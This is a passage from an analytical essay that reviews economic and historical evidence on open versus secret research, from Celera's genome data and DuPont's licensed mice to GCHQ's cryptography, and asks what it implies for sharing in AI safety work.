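The gain from sharing is hard to measure because scientists share and reuse the best findings most. If a free dataset has ten times as many users as a restricted one, it may just be better. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which access to some findings changed for reasons unrelated to their quality. They compare the amount of follow-on research (later work that builds on a finding) for those findings with the amount for similar findings whose access stayed the same.

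### Lifting restrictions on genes and mice

In 2001 Celera, a company competing with the public Human Genome Project, released a draft of the human genome. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence to sell a product based on a gene Celera had sequenced. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and give the data away.

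In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) compared 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with 2,851 others that became public in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, and 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

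Celera's genes were already less promising, because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first. When Williams adjusted for how many papers had already appeared on each gene, the gap in publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in tests from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

Comparing Celera's genes with one another avoids much of this problem. The public project made 1,047 of them freely available in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and scientists' earlier interest in a gene did not predict which year it became available. The 2003 genes soon attracted as many new papers a year as the 2002 genes. But scientists had linked fewer of the 2003 genes to any trait, even tentatively, and this gap was still there years later. The data are consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each extra year of restriction and never making it up. Overall, Williams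 estimates that the restrictions reduced follow-on research by 20 to 30 per cent.

This loss occurred even though everyone could see the data. To get a licence, a company had to tell Celera its product idea, which Celera might copy because it developed products too. Some academics were unsure what the terms allowed, and one scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. A frontier lab that lets outsiders study its models under vague terms may deter safety researchers in the same way.

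Some of the researchers who avoided Celera's genes probably studied other genes instead, as Williams acknowledges. The loss to genetics as a whole would then be smaller than 20 to 30 per cent.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), a draft of a paper published in 2016, studies a case in which restrictions ended by agreement. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for medical research, Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required researchers to report their progress every year, limited how freely they could share mice with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any product. Engineering a new mouse from scratch took at least 18 months. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use both kinds of mice under a simple free licence.

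Scientists publish a paper when they create a new kind of research mouse, and those who use the mouse later usually cite it. Murray and colleagues tracked citations to 2,171 of these papers. The agreements affected the mice described in 130 of them. Most of the other papers described "knock-out" mice, which had been freely available all along because the University of Utah never enforced its patent.

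After a two-year adjustment period, citations to the affected papers were 30 per cent higher than expected from the comparison. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years and 43 per cent after that. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while those by authors who had already cited it rose by 13 per cent, which could be due to chance. The new papers also covered new subjects, judging by their keywords.

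A high price deters laboratories from testing unusual ideas that may lead nowhere, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Laboratories that already have the mice can continue with familiar work. This would explain why newcomers gained most when the price fell.

The gain also depended on what had been holding researchers back. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and the agreement increased their use mainly in basic research. Academics could already get Onco mice from a non-profit supplier, but DuPont still claimed part of the revenue from any product developed using them. When DuPont gave up that claim, citations rose mainly in applied journals.

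Murray and colleagues had only 28 Cre-lox papers, so their estimates for those mice are imprecise. The 30 per cent may also overstate the gain to science. If some researchers switched from knock-out mice to the newly free ones, papers on the free mice gained some of their citations at the expense of papers on knock-out mice.

Free access could also discourage people from inventing things. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the number of new engineered mice. This suggests that free access doesn't discourage academics, but it is weaker evidence about companies, which need to recover what they spend.

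Sometimes nobody restricts a material, but only one laboratory has it. Biological resource centres collect cells and microbes, check what they are and supply them to other scientists. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, a 2011 paper by Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, examined collections that moved into a centre, for unrelated reasons, some time after scientists had first described the materials. After the move, papers about those materials gained citations relative to comparable papers.

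Because the centres both check and distribute materials, it is hard to tell from the study how much of the benefit comes from easier access and how much from greater trust. Safety research could use something similar, such as a library of AI models with known hidden faults. Anyone with a new test for these faults could try it on the same models as everyone else.

### Cutting scientists off

The First World War abruptly cut off scientists in Britain, France and later the United States from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or held them without scientists from the enemy side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies.

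*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) tracks citations in 160 leading journals around the First World War. The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 per cent, relative to research from home. Scientists probably hadn't seen the new enemy papers, rather than refusing to cite them, because they went on citing enemy papers from before the war.

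Iaria and colleagues tested whether this made them less productive by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side with scientists who had relied on leading research from home. Before the war, about a third of American biochemists' citations to the most important recent papers went to research from countries that became the enemy, mainly Germany, while American biologists relied much more on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from leading foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

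War disrupts science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues tested other explanations. The result held when they compared scientists in the same field and on the same side, and when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on enemy research had not died at a higher rate than others. But the war cut off visits, conversations and joint work as well as journals, so the 30 per cent includes more than the effect of missing papers.

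Scientists who relied on the most-cited 1 per cent of research from the other side lost at least twice as much output as those who relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. The key-ideas model instead counts every idea equally, so the leakage share, L, is a simple fraction of findings. If a few papers account for much of the value, a closed company could ignore most of what an open group publishes and still get most of the benefit. An open group might also give away much less by withholding a handful of its results.

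Output also fell five to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, among the more productive half of scientists as among the other half. If the same is true in AI, a frontier lab with excellent researchers gains more from reading a paper than an average university group does. In the mouse study, however, the gains went mainly to newcomers. These results may be compatible, since fees and licences chiefly exclude people with little money or no connections, whereas the war excluded nearly everyone. Free access lets more people use the research, and those who already have access benefit according to their skill.

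The war is weaker evidence about a rival that reads others' research without publishing its own, because both sides lost access at about the same time. Such a rival would mainly lose the discussion and joint work that come from being willing to talk about its own research.

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted almost all the orders at once when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that affected companies shifted their patenting to other kinds of technology, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made it harder to turn the inventions into products.

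The office chose inventions that mattered to the war, and demand for some of them would have changed in peacetime anyway. Gross's result still raises the possibility that a closed company could gradually do less of some work if secrecy makes that work less rewarding for the people doing it. The key-ideas model leaves this out because it assumes that a closed company loses nothing by its own secrecy.

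### Publishing to more people, and sooner

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Many lawyers and economists doubted that inventors learned much from reading patents. Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger tested this in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021). Before the internet, most people had to visit a patent library to read American patents. The patent office greatly expanded its network of these libraries after 1975. When one opened, patenting in the surrounding area rose by 8 to 20 per cent relative to similar areas.

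The effect disappeared once the internet made patents easy to read from anywhere, which suggests access to the documents caused it. But patents are an imperfect measure, because a nearby library may also have made it easier to patent inventions that people would have made anyway.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), by Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu, studies the effect of publishing inventions sooner, rather than of widening access to them. Before a 1999 law took effect, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent. The law made it publish most applications 18 months after filing, about two years sooner than before. The paper compares US patents with European patents on the same inventions, since the law did not affect the European patents.

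Later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Some of the speedup is almost automatic, since nobody can cite a document before it is public. The changes in what people invented are more informative. Patents in distant but related areas overlapped more, while patents that would have been very similar overlapped less. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Companies seem to have picked up ideas from more distant areas and wasted less effort on inventions that somebody else had already made.

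Avoiding duplication is a clear gain when the aim is to invent something once. In safety research, some duplication is useful, because a claim that a model is safe is more credible if several groups have tested the model separately. Publishing quickly stops people from unknowingly repeating work, but that has a downside if nobody then checks the first result.

### Sharing unfinished work

In the cases so far, the findings were complete before others could use them. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani's 2015 paper *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-On Reuse* describes a field experiment on the effects of sharing work in progress, which the forum argument recommends.

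Boudreau and Lakhani used a real computational biology problem from Harvard Medical School. The task was to write a program to analyse the genetic sequences of immune cells quickly and accurately. The 733 participants came from TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, and had about two weeks. The researchers divided them into separate groups of similar ability. In one group, everybody could see and reuse the solutions that others had submitted during the contest. In another, solutions stayed private until the end. The organisers scored each program automatically, so the experiment measured the quality of the work directly instead of counting papers or citations.

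Sharing during the contest led fewer people to take part, and those who did put in less effort. Their programs still scored higher on average, because they concentrated on improving the approaches that were already doing well. Participants who worked in secret tried a wider range of approaches, and their scores varied more.

An invented example shows how faster improvement can narrow the search. Suppose ten programmers start with the same approach, and each finds one improvement a day, worth one point. If they work in secret, each reaches 14 points after 14 days. If they share every evening and no two improvements overlap, each gains ten points a day.

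Now suppose that this approach can never score more than 60. Another could reach 200, but each programmer has only a 10 per cent chance of trying it. If all ten work independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does. If sharing persuades nine of them to improve the first approach instead, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The programmers who share reach 60 points in six days but may then be stuck there. Those who work in secret have low scores at that point, but there is a good chance that one of them has found the better approach.

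Whether teams should share their work or work separately depends on how much time is left and whether the best approach is already known. One compromise is to let teams work separately at first and share once there are several approaches to compare. Otherwise, if every safety researcher adopts the first method that does well on a test for deception, they may all overlook a kind of deception that the method cannot detect.

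Openness led researchers to explore more widely in the mouse study but less widely here, probably because of what they shared. Researchers can use the same kind of mouse to study many questions, so they can pursue more of those questions when the mice are easier to get. A high-scoring program answers one question, so others are inclined to copy it. Safety researchers who want both speed and variety might share their models, data and software immediately, but let a few teams attempt the same problem before they see one another's solutions.

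Because Boudreau and Lakhani assigned people to groups themselves, differences in the quality of the ideas are unlikely to explain the result. But the contest was short and had a clear goal, conditions that favour sharing. Open-ended research seldom has an automatic score to show which unfinished ideas are worth copying. The experiment also had no outside competitor that could read the shared solutions while hiding its own.

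### Helping others and taking their business

A company's research can help another company by giving it ideas, or harm it by taking its customers. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these two effects in their 2013 paper *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*.

They used data on American companies to measure how close each pair was in two respects. Companies that patented in similar fields were close in technology, and companies that sold in similar industries were close competitors. Companies are often close in one respect but not the other. For example, a maker of medical scanners and a maker of cameras may both work on image sensors without competing for customers.

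Bloom and colleagues found that a firm tended to benefit when companies with similar technology spent more on research, but its market value tended to fall when its competitors did. An industry-wide boom could raise every company's research spending and profits together, so they used changes in federal and state tax breaks to isolate the effect of the research. The benefits outweighed the losses, and society's return on research spending was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it.

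Two frontier labs do similar research and sell competing products, so each can benefit from the other's research but can also lose customers because of it. A university safety group sells nothing that competes with a lab's products, so it can learn from the lab's papers without that risk. The lab also gives up little by helping the group, unless the group publishes what it learned where competitors can read it.

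Bloom and colleagues also found that small companies' research benefited other companies less, because more of it was in technological niches. An open safety group with a narrow specialism may likewise give a frontier lab little it can use, but other open groups would also learn less from it.

This study measures the effect of companies' spending on research, much of which they try to keep secret. It shows that a good deal of knowledge spreads anyway, but not how much more would spread if companies published their research, or what would happen to a company that published while its competitors did not.

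### Applying the measurements to AI safety

These studies mostly measure how much a field gains as a whole. None of them measures how much more the open researchers gain than the closed company does, which is the relevant figure in a race to build advanced AI first. If publication makes both sides 30 per cent faster, it doesn't help either one catch up.

Even if the company gained nothing from the sharing, a 30 per cent gain would often be too small for the team to overtake it. In the earlier example, a team of 20 needed 14.6 years by itself and a closed company of 40 needed 7.3. If sharing makes the team 30 per cent faster, it needs 11.3 years. At 50 per cent it needs 9.8, and the company still finishes well ahead. The team overtakes the company only if sharing at least doubles the team's speed.

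The comparison somewhat understates the potential benefit of sharing, because the scientists in most of these studies could already read nearly everything else in their field and gained access only to a few more genes or one more kind of mouse. Open teams that start out working entirely alone might gain much more from pooling everything they know. But few research groups are that isolated, and safety researchers who already read one another's papers would probably see gains closer to those measured in the studies than to the fivefold gain in the model.

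The evidence bears more directly on whether safety knowledge will be ready in time, because that depends on the field's total progress. In the earlier invented case, a dangerous system becomes possible in 24 months, and safety researchers need 30 months to learn how to control it. If sharing makes their knowledge grow 30 per cent faster, they need 23 months and finish a month before the system becomes possible. With a 20 per cent gain, they need 25 months and finish a month late. If capability researchers also learn enough from the same papers to build the system two months sooner, safety researchers finish a month late even with the 30 per cent gain.

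Citations to the affected mice rose by 22 per cent at first, and the 43 per cent increase came only after about five years. The lag should be shorter in AI, because AI researchers publish and build on one another's work much faster than geneticists did around 2000. But if dangerous capabilities are only a year or two away, it makes sense to plan on only the early gain.

AI researchers can already read most published papers free, often within days of their completion, so they have less to gain from the kind of access that patent libraries provided. They may gain more from sharing things that outsiders cannot easily make for themselves. For example, creating a Cre-lox mouse took a laboratory at least 18 months, and university groups usually cannot afford to train a frontier model.

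The agreements with DuPont gave academics access to the mice, but companies still needed a commercial licence. Research increased without DuPont having to give its competitors the same terms.

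## Have open groups beaten closed rivals before?

The studies of genes, mice and patents could not show whether an open group gains more than its closed rival. Past contests between such groups are better evidence. Three well-documented ones are the race to sequence the human genome, the invention of modern cryptography by both academics and intelligence agencies, and the improvement of steam engines in Cornish mines.

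These three cases are famous, so they are a poor sample. Historians can study a secret project only after somebody reveals it, and few people write histories of open projects that failed. *Removing Knowledge* roughly estimates that classified knowledge in the United States is five to ten times as large as the open literature. If that is nearly right, closed groups may have won many contests that outsiders have never heard of. The two sides in each case also had much the same goal. None had an open side working on safety while a closed side worked on power, so the cases are mainly evidence about which side reaches a shared goal first.

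### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project was a public effort, begun in 1990, to work out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Its leaders met in Bermuda in February 1996 and agreed that laboratories should put every newly assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters online, preferably within a day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists studying a nematode worm, who had shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work.

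Scientists seldom have much reason to share work this early, and many at the meeting were reluctant. One said that nightly release would make it obvious whenever a laboratory had a bad fortnight. Centres often fell short of daily release, and in 1997 some still released data only every three months. The rule held as well as it did because two funders, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing and made rapid release a condition of their grants. When Germany planned to give a group of drug companies three months' private access to its data, American officials warned that this would put it outside the project. By 1998 Germany had exempted its sequencing centres from the plan.

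In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and his partners announced the company that became Celera. It planned to sequence the human genome sooner and more cheaply than the public project, patent some genes, and sell access to its data. It promised to release data every three months but never did, so the public laboratories could not see its data even though it could download everything they produced. An open safety group is in the same position as those laboratories when a frontier lab reads its papers.

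The public project brought its finishing date forward from 2005 to 2003, concentrated the work in five centres and bought the same new sequencing machines as Celera. Robert Waterston, who ran one of the centres, credited both better machines and Celera's announcement for the faster pace, according to The Scientist's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*. California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams* cites a newspaper report that the public project also copied Celera's technique for linking pieces of sequence and its heavy use of computing.

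The race ended in a tie, which an official at the US Department of Energy negotiated. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000 and published them a day apart in February 2001. In the key-ideas model, an open pool can at best tie with a rival that uses everything the pool publishes. But this tie does little to confirm the model, because it was negotiated.

### How much did Celera owe to its rival?

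Celera read short random fragments from the whole genome and used computers to fit them together by their overlaps. The public project first divided the genome into large chunks whose positions it knew, and then did the same within each chunk. When Celera published, it had read each letter about five times on average, and it combined these readings with the public data.

In March 2002, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera's result was not an independent sequence. Celera had cut the public sequence into pieces of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by half, before giving them to its software. The three suspected that such regular pieces would fit back together, and tested this on the finished sequence of one chromosome. Half of the reassembled chromosome lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000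 letters, compared with about 2,000 when they used the same amount of sequence in randomly chosen pieces. Celera had also used the public project's maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes.

Celera's scientists replied in April. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues said the test was too easy because that chromosome is about 1 per cent of the genome and its sequence was already finished, while most of the public data was rough. When they repeated the test with all the public data and allowed for errors, the figure for the same chromosome fell from 421,000 letters to about 20,000. They said the overall order came from Celera's own 27 million readings, taken in pairs a known distance apart. Half of Celera's sequence lay in linked stretches of more than 3.5 million letters, compared with less than 0.3 million for the public version.

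The reply is persuasive about who put the pieces in order but less so about Celera's independence, since Celera had published no version made from its own data alone, and Myers and colleagues did not address the use of the public maps.

Celera later made a version of the genome that relied much less on its rival. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, by Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, describes how the company used its own readings and a limited set of public ones. This version agreed with the nearly complete 2003 reference sequence on the order and direction of 97 per cent of the material. So Celera could do most of the assembly by itself, but it finished this version in December 2001, 11 months after the one behind its published analysis.

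Reading the public data may therefore have saved Celera most of a year. The saving could have been smaller, because Celera already had a sequence and was in no hurry to make another, or larger, because its software had improved in the meantime. Either way, the public project would probably have published its draft alone if Celera had been unable to read its data.

Waterston and colleagues ended their paper with the line "When speed truly matters, openness is the answer." Their evidence was that openness had made their competitor faster, which supports the view that sharing speeds up a field but counts against it putting the open side ahead.

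The public project nevertheless largely achieved its aim of producing a genome that no company could control. Celera could restrict use of a gene's sequence only until the public laboratories had sequenced it too, though Williams estimates that even this brief restriction reduced later research. Safety researchers could succeed in the same way if their aim is to stop a useful method from becoming one company's property. A tie would be much less useful to people who want to build advanced AI first because they don't trust anyone else to build it.

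### Secret and open cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it.

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls finding a wartime report on a telephone scheme in which the listener hid the speaker's voice by adding noise to the line, then subtracted the noise. The two people didn't have to agree on a secret in advance. Ellis proved in January 1970 that written messages could be protected in a similar way, but he didn't know enough number theory to find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973.

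Academics did not know about this work. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Whitfield Diffie, who worked on the problem with Martin Hellman, dates the open discovery to the spring of 1975. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a practical method, now called RSA, that was essentially the same as Cocks's. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, GCHQ could read all the academic papers but did not disclose its own work until 1997.

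The secret side had a longer lead in code-breaking. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the difference changes. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used it against the Data Encryption Standard, a 16-round cipher that IBM had designed and the US government had adopted in the 1970s. Their attack broke an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer. For versions with up to 15 rounds, it was faster than trying every key.

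The full cipher held up because its designers already knew about the attack. Coppersmith revealed in 1994, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, that IBM had built in safeguards from the start, around 1974. As a result, an attacker would need to choose more than a million gigabytes of text and obtain the encrypted versions.

These dates give a rough measure of the secret side's lead:

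| Finding | Secret side | Open side | Secret side's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | Spring 1975 | About 5 years |
| A practical method (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| A way to agree on a key in public | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Codes based on the "knapsack" problem | Not found | October 1977 | None |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 1974 | July 1990 | About 16 years |

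GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography shrank from five years to nothing. The three months in the table are an underestimate, because Malcolm Williamson, who found that method at GCHQ, wrote it up long after he thought of it. Still, the academics moved faster, taking about two years to get from a formulation of the problem to aesult comparable to Cocks's method, while GCHQ took three years and ten months to get there from Ellis's proof. Diffie and Hellman's best-known paper on the problem appeared in November 1976, and RSA followed within five months. Ellis could share the problem only with colleagues who had security clearance, whereas Diffie and Hellman shared it with every mathematician who read their paper. This is only one comparison, and GCHQ may not have treated the problem as urgent.

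The 16-year lead is harder to dismiss. Academics could attack the public cipher from the mid-1970s, but it took them until 1990 to publish a method that IBM's designers had known all along. Outsiders cannot tell how large the secret side's lead is today. The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* recounts that Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say he knew of no stronger attack on the cipher, and that Coppersmith did not answer.

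How much a lead matters also depends on what its holder does with it. GCHQ's discovery gave the public nothing for more than 20 years, and businesses and banks came to use the academics' versions of the methods. IBM and the US government also kept an attack secret, differential cryptanalysis, which preserved an American advantage over other countries, but they put the defence against it into a cipher that anyone could use.

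This is the closest parallel to safety work in the three cases, and it is a form of selective disclosure. From 1977, when the cipher became a US standard, until 1990, its users were protected against an attack they had never heard of. But the designers could not explain some of their choices without revealing the attack, so outsiders suspected them of hiding a weakness. Other cipher designers had no way of knowing they needed the same protection. A lab that quietly fixes a dangerous fault in its own model leaves its competitors in the same position.

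### Steam engines in Cornwall

Cornish copper and tin mines used steam engines to pump out water, but coal was expensive because it came by sea. James Watt patented a much more efficient engine in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent until 1800. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mines a share of the fuel they saved and sued engineers who built rival designs. Alessandro Nuvolari's 2004 paper *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* describes what happened after the patent expired.

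In 1811, a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the engines in the district. It gave each engine's design, its engineer's name and its "duty", the amount of water it raised for each bushel of coal. Engineers could see which changes worked and copy them. Richard Trevithick introduced a high-pressure engine in 1812 without patenting it, and others improved on it. The average duty in the reports roughly tripled over the next 30 years.

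Nuvolari explains the sharing by who stood to gain from it. Engineers moved from mine to mine, so a high published performance figure brought them more work. Many investors owned shares in several mines and profited when all the engines improved. Neither group lost much when a neighbour copied a good idea. Safety researchers are in a similar position when they share a method for preventing accidents that would hurt the whole industry, unlike a company selling AI models against close competitors.

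This case compares a period of patent control with a later period of sharing, so it was not really a contest between an open group and a secretive one. Watt's rivals could read his patent but could not legally use the design, and Boulton and Watt had largely left Cornwall by the time the reports began. Engineers in the later period also had other advantages, including better boilers and more experience. The case is good evidence that competitors will share when their incentives favour it, but it does little to show that they would have beaten a closed firm that was reading their reports.

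### Does secrecy weaken those who keep it?

The closed side did well in two of the three cases. But Kantrowitz (1989) argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that a closed side's advantage should not last. He accepted that an open country gives information to its adversaries, but argued that it gains more than they do. The essay is about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry.

Kantrowitz thought that secret projects were bad at taking in new ideas and worse at correcting mistakes. Anyone can fix an ordinary error, but some errors are "cherished" because correcting them would embarrass powerful people or cost them money. In open science, an outsider can expose such an error in a journal, but critics in a secret project can appeal only to their superiors, and the dispute becomes political. The damage should be greatest when a project attempts a large advance, because it will make more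 unexpected mistakes.

Secrecy also lets people hide waste and failure, and others who see them get away with it learn to do the same. Because these habits take time to spread, Kantrowitz expected secrecy to work well at first. The American scientific organisations of the Second World War, for example, were new, and their staff brought the standards of open science with them. Kantrowitz admitted that researchers, including himself, tend to be biased in favour of openness.

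The essay gives few examples of secrecy slowly ruining an organisation, and some obvious facts count against the claim. Companies develop most of their products in secret and still function. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and it is not clear that they were worse at their work in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Their budgets grew over that time, which could have hidden a decline, but anyone who claims that secrecy causes one should be able to show it happening.

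Whether secrecy helps an organisation in the long run depends largely on whether the harm it causes grows over time. Suppose secrecy makes an organisation 20 per cent more effective against its rivals, because they cannot copy it, but uncorrected mistakes make it 10 per cent less effective. Secrecy is a net advantage for as long as those figures hold. But if the loss from mistakes starts at zero and rises by two percentage points a year, it will outweigh the gain after ten years.

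Cryptography is the best test because it is the only case in which the closed side had been secretive for a long time. GCHQ and its predecessor had worked in secret for half a century when Ellis wrote his proof, and GCHQ still made the discovery first, which is hard to reconcile with steady decay. Its lead then shrank, which fits Kantrowitz's prediction better, but a simpler explanation is that many more academics had taken up the subject.

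Kantrowitz also used cryptography as an example. The US National Security Agency had objected that a handful of academics might show other countries that their own codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that, if so, a small open programme could find things that large secret ones had missed, and the same might be true of American codes. A year later, Biham and Shamir published an attack that cryptographers working in secret had known about since the 1970s. GCHQ had missed the knapsack codes, but these turned out to be insecure. Shamir, an academic, broke the original version in 1982, and everyone could then read why it had failed, which is the kind of public correction that Kantrowitz had in mind.

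The genome race cannot settle the question, because Celera was less than three years old when it published. Its scientists had trained in open laboratories, like the wartime recruits in Kantrowitz's account. Many researchers at frontier labs also came from universities where publishing was normal. If Kantrowitz is right, these labs are still in the period when secrecy harms their work least, and they could develop a dangerous capability before it slows them down much.

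## How much do companies disclose, and how long do their secrets last?

GCHQ hid its work on public-key cryptography for more than 20 years. Companies seldom keep secrets that long, because they have to sell what they make and cannot stop their staff from leaving. A frontier lab's gains from secrecy, and its losses from working apart from other labs, depend on how much it withholds and how soon its rivals find out.

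### Secrecy in ordinary industries

Manufacturers rely on secrecy more than on patents. In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed managers at 1,478 American industrial research laboratories. They asked for what share of the laboratory's recent innovations each kind of protection had worked. The average answers were as follows:

| Protection | New products | New processes |
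|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time (getting there first) | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing strengths | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because companies often protect one innovation in several ways.

The figures for processes, or ways of making things, are probably the better guide to AI, because a company can use a process for years without outsiders seeing it. Customers use a finished AI model but never see how the lab trained it. A patent on a training method would be hard to enforce, and the lab would have to publish the method to get one. When the managers explained why they had not patented a recent invention, 24 per cent gave this disclosure as their main reason.

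Secrecy had also become more important, though Cohen and colleagues did not know why. In a similar survey in 1983, it was among the two most effective protections for new products in none of 33 comparable industries. By 1994, it was among the top two in 24 of them.

Computer makers relied more on lead time, which worked for 61 per cent of their new products, than on secrecy, which worked for 44 per cent. In a fast-moving industry, a secret only has to last until the next product is ready. If a lab releases a better model every four months, and rivals need six months to work out how it made the last one, the lab will have released its next model before they catch up.

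In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked.

Using the information takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses citations to measure the spread of ideas. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's at least partly because a company has to produce something before it can cite anyone else. They suggest that a rival may know about a finding for a year or two before it produces work that builds on it.

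*The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers at rival firms informally trading know-how. Engineers often need know-how that nobody has published, and the people most likely to have it work for competitors. This weakens the 2011 forum argument that secretive developers cut themselves off from technical help, because a company can publish nothing while its engineers still swap advice with friends elsewhere.

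### Do companies hide research or do less of it?

American companies published much less science after 1980. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched more than 450,000 scientific articles to the listed companies whose employees wrote them. Between 1980 and 2006, the average number of articles per publishing company fell by about 60 per cent, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that published little, but companies already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, by about 25 per cent a decade. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

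Arora and colleagues think the companies were mostly doing less research rather than hiding more of it. If research had stayed as useful but publishing had become more costly, investors should have put a higher value on a company's existing scientific reputation. Instead, the link between a company's stock of publications and its market value weakened by nearly half. This evidence is indirect, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot rule out a change in publishing habits.

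Rivals' use of the research may be one reason for the decline. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto developed the graphical user interface in the 1970s, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. The laser printer, which was closer to Xerox's main business, repaid the company's investment. In AI, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, a rival, built its GPT models on it.

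Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, tested whether this pattern was general by tracing which patents cited companies' scientific papers. Companies published more when their own patents used their science, and less when rivals' patents did. In a 2020 draft covering 3,807 companies, the researchers estimated that doubling the citations from rivals goes with about 5 per cent fewer papers. The figure is about 10 per cent when they use differences in research tax credits to separate rivals' behaviour from changes that affect everyone. They do not claim to have proved that rivals' use of a company's science causes it to publish less.

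The pressure has grown. In 1990, companies' patents were as likely to cite their own science as a rival's, but by 2015 they cited rivals' science twice as often, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer measure research by counting papers, so a company that stopped doing research would look the same in their data as one that kept doing it but stopped publishing. Frontier AI labs are spending more on research than ever, so if they publish less, they are probably withholding more research rather than doing less.

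### What AI companies disclose

On average, AI companies disclose less than half of what one group of researchers thinks they should. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they revealed about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

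The drop since 2024 probably overstates how much disclosure fell, because Wan and colleagues introduced new criteria and added companies. But some companies they had scored before also lost points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six each, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Meta and Mistral account for about 70 per cent of the points these six companies lost, so the average is a poor guide to the typical frontier lab. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

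Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Details about the data and computing power would especially help a competitor trying to build a similar model.

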